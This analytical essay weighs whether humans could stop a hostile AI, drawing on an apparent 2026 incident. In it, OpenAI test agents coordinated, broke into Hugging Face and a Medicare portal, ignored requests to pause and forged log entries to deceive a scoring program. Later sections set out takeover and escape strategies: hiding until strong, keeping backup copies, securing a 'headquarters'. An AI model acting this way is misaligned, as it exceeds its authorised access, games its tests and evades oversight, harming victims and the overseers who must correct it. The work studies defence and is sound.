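The agents' messages offer some evidence on whether copies of one AI conspire more reliably than people do. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them joined the attack, many after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. One agent became a kind of manager and gave out about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active.

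The agents did not always work well together, though. A few called the attack unethical and left, and some took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. One agent's programs kept blocking another group's work, and the agent ignored the group's requests to pause. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when a second agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents that obey such messages are easy to organise, but an opponent able to post its own messages might mislead them just as easily.

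### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the alert came from monitoring software that uses AI to pick out suspicious events. Staff cut the agents off on 13 July. To work out what had happened, they tried to give records of the attack to leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a victim from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

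Titotal suggested that a weaker AI that cooperates with people could help them against a stronger one, and this case is a modest real example. It also shows that an organisation may be unable to use a resource it owns or rents. Hugging Face had access to better models, but they were useless to it that week.

It is uncertain how much credit the defence deserves. Many of the agents, including every central organiser of the attack that METR identified, had stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and METR does not know why. Far fewer agents were therefore still active when Hugging Face cut them off.

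When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active on its own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research system there. An alarm that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

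The week of ignorance could have had more serious consequences. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A victim that does not know who is attacking it may also retaliate against the wrong country.

### The warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as a list of missed chances. Agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed this and saw agents using the internet without authorisation. On 27 June an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service they used for messages, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI then rebuilt the service and closed the route the agents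 had used.

The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way onto the internet. OpenAI had repaired the service but had not changed what the agents were trying to do, and the managers handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been cooperating. Similarly, when KataGo's developers repaired one weakness, a retrained attacker found another.

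In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found another sign. On 13 May, agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and sent odd files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other researchers thought this looked like a search for ways in, but found no evidence that it had succeeded. OpenAI had already disclosed part of the episode in August. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. He is probably right if OpenAI would have stopped the training in response, but the way it responded to the alarm in June gives some reason to doubt that.

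### Twelve weeks in Australia

The Hugging Face agents carried out thousands of actions and crashed a service. A less conspicuous intrusion took much longer to find. On 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

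Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, and staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

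| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| The victim knew | By 13 July (2 days) | 11 September (84 days) |
| OpenAI connected it with its agents | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |

OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened. The company took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to decide to report it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting. An agent's intelligence did not cause this part of the delay. Kwon also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and agreed that it might never have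 come to light without OpenAI's email. The government owned the portal and had laws to protect it, but neither could help until the government knew about the breach.

### The cases nobody has found

The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table omits intrusions that nobody has discovered yet. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had applied such pressure.

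Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, has also had agents break into other organisations' sites, although it told the Australian inquiry that a search of hundreds of millions of records had found no Australian cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

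OpenAI's search for further incidents shows how useful humanity's resources can be once people decide to use them. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data going back to November 2025, using about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An attacker cannot easily hide from a search on that scale, but OpenAI can run one only because the agents ran on its own computers and left records there.

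Those records are not completely reliable either. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 it studied, METR found false entries made by agents testing ways to change the account of their own actions. The tests were small, and in the cases METR saw, the false entries were meant to deceive the scoring program rather than people. METR warns that it may have missed larger changes, since a better forgery would be harder to spot.

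### Whoever owns the machines can stop them

Once OpenAI started investigating, it could act without needing anything from the agents. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked ExploitGym from running the next day. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and had locked away the files needed to run the model, though it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also paused some training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it restarted that run on 28 August.

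The agents had more access than anyone intended, and their owner still switched them off. This is the episode's best evidence for people who take comfort from the example of the armed child. But nobody has shown that the agents were seeking control or trying to stay switched on; they were trying to pass a test. METR's inquiry did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, so it does not show how a shutdown would go against an AI that had prepared for one.

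People on the other side of the dispute have a similar difficulty. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a well-known technology company, without any human direction, which would have sounded far-fetched a few years ago. But they were not superintelligent. They misunderstood their own test, got in one another's way and did nothing with their access that threatened the company's survival. Getting into a company's computers is also much easier than controlling the company, because its staff can change the passwords and rebuild the machines.

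The law gave people another kind of control, but only over OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach was illegal, and Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise. The threat of prosecution can make a company more careful, but it would do little to control an AI that had no owner.

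OpenAI thinks better monitoring would have prevented the attack. When it ran its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, on the old records, the system raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a new test, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had improved its monitoring with the July attack in mind, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

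Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests. This monitoring has had one real trial so far. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it allowed OpenAI to warn the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but still more than three times as long as the agents in July took to get from one of Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access across several groups of its servers.

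## A hostile AI found early, and one found late

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own machines and had made no plans to resist. The armed-child argument is strongest when an AI does intend to defeat humanity, but people find out while it still runs in a few data centres on electricity supplied by humans. Titotal imagines all the world's militaries combined against such an AI, with a missile heading for its servers at 800 km/h.

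The missile would usually be unnecessary, since staff at the data centre or the electricity company could switch the machines off. It might also be too slow. At 800 km/h, a missile launched from 1,000 km away takes 75 minutes to arrive. If the AI's files totalled one terabyte, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them elsewhere in about 13 minutes. People would therefore have to cut the connection first and know that no copy had already been sent. Here, finding an AI "early" means finding it while people know where all its copies are and can reach them.

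### A game with no winning strategy

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks a lone AI would lose even if it were not found early. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he supposes that an AI is a hundred times smarter than a person at every kind of problem people work on. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent must conquer every nation without dying, starting with whatever it has. Hoel says no strategy can win this game consistently because some positions have no winning move, just as the AI would lose at chess to a mediocre player if it had only a king and pawns.

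His other example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build armies in real time. Hoel thinks that great human players could consistently beat the AI if it had to start 30 seconds late. Thinking a hundred times faster than they do would not make its factories build a hundred times faster. An AI fighting humanity, he says, would be like a player with one worker on a map covered with enemy bases.

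Hoel also claims that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because small uncertainties grow and spoil predictions. AISafety.info says almost the opposite, that superior skill is useful only when the set of possible strategies is large and complex. Either can be right, depending on whether the complexity adds good options or only makes outcomes harder to predict. Hoel asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One of his readers answers that the AI wouldn't need to if its plan worked in any weather.

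The weakest part of Hoel's argument is the assumption that the AI acts alone. A program can copy itself, and a small force can gain allies. Cortés began with 500 men but besieged Tenochtitlan with a huge allied army. The StarCraft example could also favor the AI. Both players know when the game starts, but an AI that began to build before anyone noticed would have the head start. Another reader thinks people will voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI, which would put humans in the no-win position.

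The reader who answered the question about the weather agrees with Hoel that there is no need to worry, but for a different reason. The reader argues that staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, so a sensible AI would look for a safe niche rather than risk an attempt at conquest. That would be reassuring if people left the AI alone there, but if they kept trying to delete it, it would have a reason to want more power than survival alone requires.

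### Chances to intervene

In a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that humans would have many chances to stop an AI before it could destroy them. AI systems depend on people to mine the metals, make the chips, lay the cables and run the power stations. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and want to preserve humanity, much as people need to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines had taken over the whole chain of production, from mining to data centres. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software. They say that people could reconsider at each major step, and could also intervene before giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

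Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive and working, but only while the dependence lasts. It does not give the AI a reason to obey them or to keep everyone alive. Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI, as companies already do with fraudulent emails. That would help against ordinary deception, but it would not stop a company from building power stations and robots for profit.

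*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), sets this argument out formally and separates the chances to stop an AI before superintelligence from those after it. They think the later chances are worth little. A superintelligence could gain money and access in much the way that AISafety.info describes, keep backup copies in many places, and become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would badly disrupt society. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" They quote his question and answer that the AI would have expected this and prepared for it.

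Their reply is persuasive about backup copies, which take minutes to make. It is less persuasive about resources. They infer from the definition of superintelligence that the AI would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help, but the definition concerns cognitive performance, which alone doesn't give an AI a chip factory. An AI might already have thousands of copies of itself but still need people to repair the machines they run on.

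Swoboda and colleagues see more hope in deciding not to build a superintelligence, which the psychologist Steven Pinker has summed up as "don't build one". But developers would have to recognise in advance that a system was dangerous, and all of them would have to refrain from building it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. OpenAI has since paused some of its training, but only after its agents had broken into another company.

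### Force against an AI that has spread

If nobody intervenes in time, governments may face an AI with copies all over the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He considered three kinds of action: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. The table breaks these down further.

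| Option | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States | Buildings shield equipment, and backups may survive |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably foreign | The AI might set up other routes |
| Shutting down the root name servers | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | The AI could use numerical addresses instead of names |
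| Disconnecting cables and exchanges | Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of undersea cables | Satellites and private links would remain |
| "Digital vermin" | Programs that spread and use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI might learn to remove them |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | An AI that finds the hostile one and deletes it | Controls might make it too weak to win |

The pulse comes from nuclear explosions in space, which induce sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At the maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components in many devices. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be well shielded. One explosion produces a field near the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres.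 Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The same explosions would probably wreck electricity grids. This might deprive the AI of power, but people would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight it. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using a pulse sensibly would hold.

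An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but it would still disrupt banking, public safety and industry. It would also be incomplete. The root name servers help computers find a website's numerical address from its name. If they all stopped, stored records would keep much of the system working for about a day, and an AI might never need the names, which exist mainly for people's convenience. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and over 1,000 exchanges connect networks on land, so nobody could disconnect them all quickly. Even a successful shutdown would only keep the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete those copies without the internet.

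Vermeer thinks the AI tools seem more likely to work, though they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while a fugitive AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But a tool strong enough to defeat the fugitive might itself escape human control.

He concludes that existing methods may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide. This is a worst case, because he also assumes that the AI can survive without human maintenance. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which are most likely to work against an AI found early. His study therefore shows how much less useful force becomes once the AI has spread, not that force is useless.

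He also leaves out plans that would need long negotiation during a crisis. If countries had agreed beforehand who would disconnect what, they could act together on many local targets. Gruetzemacher (2026) says very little work addresses what to do after an AI begins operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

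Governments would first need to know what they were fighting. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials advising the president after rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. After the real attack on Hugging Face, the two companies took about a week to work out who was responsible, even though both were free to share what they knew, and rival governments might take longer.

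### Killing everyone is harder than winning

RAND has also studied whether an AI could kill every human. Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any AI to wipe them out. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

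They found that launching all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. The explosions could not reach everyone, irradiate all the usable farmland, or put as much ash into the air as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could probably come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. They also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which are far more potent greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot for people.

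According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and keep its actions hidden, and the ability to keep operating without people. The last would be especially hard, because the AI would have to hunt for survivors after the society that built and repaired its machines had collapsed.

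This is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but much weaker evidence that humans would win, because Vermeer's team set aside outcomes short of extinction, including the collapse of society. The 800,000 survivors of his hypothetical disease could hardly run a power grid, let alone search the world's computers for a hostile program. People could also lose control of their future without anyone dying, if the AI took over the institutions and machines they depended on.

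### Are nuclear weapons the child's gun?

Nuclear weapons are like the child's gun in that they can destroy a target far more intelligent than the person who fires them. But the child can see the genius clearly and does not hurt himself by firing. An AI's computers are in cities and on industrial estates, and share a power grid with the people who own the weapons, so a nuclear strike on the computers would hurt those people too.

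If the AI is in one known building, a nuclear weapon would destroy it, but so would an ordinary bomb, and switching off the power would probably be enough. If it has spread to thousands of buildings, nuclear weapons would do terrible damage to people and might still miss some copies. Nuclear weapons therefore add little to humanity's other defences.

They might still be useful as a threat. An AI that needs a working power grid would also lose from a nuclear war, so it has a reason not to provoke one. But humans would have to convince it that they were willing to ruin their own countries, and Schelling doubted that responsible governments could easily make such threats believable. The threat would also weaken as the AI became able to maintain itself. Vermeer worries that shielded robots and stored backups could survive a pulse that crippled human society, and an AI with enough of both might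 have less to fear from a war than people would.

Humanity also differs from the child in that its nuclear weapons are split among nine countries, which keep them mainly to deter one another. An AI that made one country's attack look like another's might be able to turn those weapons against humans without controlling them. Richards and colleagues add that a flawed and fairly stupid AI could cause a nuclear disaster if a government let it decide when to launch. They expect wide agreement that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command.

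### Threatening the people who build it

Force may be more useful earlier, against governments and companies that are still building a dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states might sabotage one another's computers to stop such projects. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

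A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of the AI. The state therefore threatens to disable the project, by secret sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They contrast this situation with proposals for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

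This use of force is aimed at the people who are about to build the AI, which avoids some of the problems of fighting the AI directly. A large data centre is easier to find than a stolen copy of a program, and the government behind it can understand a threat and has a lot to lose.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the world may end up with mutual threats of sabotage by default. Possible attacks range from cyberattacks and tampering with a rival's models to destroying data centres and chip supply chains. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of what the others are doing and can sabotage it, and both conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less about a project than the company running it.

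Hendrycks and his co-authors would bomb only as a last resort, because any attack could lead to a wider war. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if large projects become good at resisting cyberattacks and sabotage, missiles may be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. States would then have to choose between starting a war over a project they did not fully understand and letting it continue. Deterrence might still gain time, which could be worthwhile if people used it to make AI safer, but it would do nothing about an AI that had already escaped.

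### Why a capable AI would wait

All the scenarios that favour humans depend on somebody noticing the danger while the AI is still weak. The main reply is that a capable AI would stay hidden until it was sure to win. One of titotal's readers adds that if people discovered the AI on a laboratory's servers, it would probably have escaped already.

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then move quickly when they see a chance to succeed together. He expects hostile AIs to behave well most of the time while their numbers grow. A few might cause trouble and get caught, but he doubts that these warning signs would make the whole world stop using AI.

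This is a strong reply, but waiting is also risky for the AI. Developers regularly retrain and replace their systems. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of winning if it attacks now and a 50% chance if it survives undetected for another year. It gains by waiting unless its chance of being replaced or caught in that year is more than 98%. If waiting would only improve its chance from 1% to 2%, because people were also strengthening their defences, a 50% risk of replacement would cancel the gain.

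The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes why an early hostile AI might have to act before it was ready. Its developers will want to build a more capable successor, perhaps with its help. The AI would like the successor to share its goals, but it would have to instill them in secret, and human researchers have found it hard to give an AI particular goals. If the AI can't solve this problem, its successor may threaten its plans as much as humans do. It may therefore decide to flee and try to secure its own existence. In the post's scenario, the developers notice, and several alarmed employees tell the public.

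So the claim that a hostile AI would hide until it was sure to win applies best to one that is already very capable and in no danger of replacement. A weaker one might reveal itself because it misjudged its chances or risked being replaced if it waited. People would learn most from such a failure if it happened before AI systems ran much of the economy, but Karnofsky's warning about scattered incidents would still apply.

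### When the AIs are the stronger side

Karnofsky's main argument is that even AIs only as capable as humans working from a computer could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, they coordinated, and they acquired enough equipment. In this essay, he assumes without argument that they would want to, and asks what would happen next.

His estimate of their number starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Then

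10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year with as much computation as the training used. That is over a thousand times as many workers as Google or Intel had when he wrote, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

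These figures come from Karnofsky's reading of a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes that such AI arrives around 2036 and that running it takes about a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. If it took ten times as much, the same total computation would support only 30 million copies. The result also depends on how much computation training takes, and on the owners using that much again to run copies. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate for GPT-5 is about 200,000 instances at once, roughly 1/1,500 of Karnofsky's figure. But even 30 million skilled workers who could share what they learned would be an enormous workforce.

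At first these copies would be easy to attack, because most would run in a few large data centres. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need a "headquarters", a property where people could not easily shut them down. They could ask human allies to rent land and servers, or secretly use a company's machines while its records showed them working for the company. If AIs already operated military drones, they might defend a territory themselves or make a deal with a government. Outsiders might hesitate to attack a headquarters that had weapons and human supporters, especially if its purpose was unclear, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

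Restricting the number of AIs would not necessarily remove the danger. Karnofsky imagines a world with few AIs but plenty of computers for rent. An AI that escaped could copy itself a few times, recruit some people and earn money for more servers, and from outside this might look like an ordinary group of investors. With fewer AIs running, more computers would be free for the escaped one to use.

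The argument's most doubtful claim is that so many AIs would act together against people. Humans would presumably use other AIs for defence, so the human side might have the most copies. Karnofsky replies that a balance between different companies' AIs would not help if the AIs had more in common with one another than with their owners. That is possible, but systems with different training might also have conflicting aims. Lee's objection about factories also limits the argument, because 300 million office workers do not automatically have a mine or a chip plant.

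Companies may remove that limit themselves. As they buy robots and let AI systems run factories and vehicles, they give AIs direct control of more of humanity's physical strength. RAND warned in a 2025 paper on robotics and AI that governments had no straightforward way to limit risky combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation. According to the armed-child argument, the side with the weapons can beat a smarter opponent. By the same reasoning, AIs that came to operate the weapons, factories and power stations would beat us even if they were no cleverer than we are.

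### A simple contest model

A formula can illustrate how skill and growth combine. Let x be the AI's resources, y the resources humanity uses against it, and a the number of units of human resources that one unit of the AI's resources can match. Suppose that

AI's chance of winning = ax / (ax + y)

Economists use formulas of this kind to describe contests such as lawsuits and lobbying. The two sides are level when ax = y, as under Lanchester's linear law. The numbers below are only an illustration, since nobody has measured a for a hostile AI. Let a be 100 and y be 10,000:

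| AI's resources (x) | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 14% |
| 64 | 39% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 80% |

An AI that people find at x = 1 almost always loses, even though each of its units is worth a hundred of theirs. One that people find at x = 100 has an even chance. If the AI's resources doubled every month, it would go from 1 to 100 in less than seven months, since seven doublings multiply them by 128.

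An AI with no advantage in skill (a = 1) would need 10,000 units to break even, which takes between 13 and 14 doublings. In this model, a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness therefore saves the AI fewer than seven doublings. As Karnofsky argues, an AI that is no better than humans at using resources still catches up if it keeps growing and nobody responds.

People can respond by increasing y or reducing x. Each halving of the AI's resources cancels one doubling. But if people don't take the threat seriously, they will leave much of their strength unused. Suppose governments commit only 1% of humanity's resources, as states often did in the small wars Mack studied. Then y is 100, and the AI has an even chance of winning at x = 1.

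The result also depends on which formula is used. If the sides were level when ax² = y², as under Lanchester's square law, the AI would need x = 1,000 to break even, or about ten doublings. The original formula gives an AI with any resources some chance of winning, whereas a lone king in chess has none against a competent player with a full army. It treats a as fixed, although the Go matches showed that one unnoticed flaw can make a much more skilled player lose. It puts money, computers, soldiers and allies on a single scale, and it leaves out secrecy, stalemates and the possibility that people would have AIs on their side.

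The formula's largest omission is that early on, the AI's resources, x, belong to somebody else. A company may be able to take them all away at once by disconnecting the machines, which would reduce both x and the AI's chance of winning to zero, however large a is. Later, if the AI has copies on other people's computers and can pay for repairs, disconnecting one data centre might only reduce x from 100 to 90, and the AI's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%.
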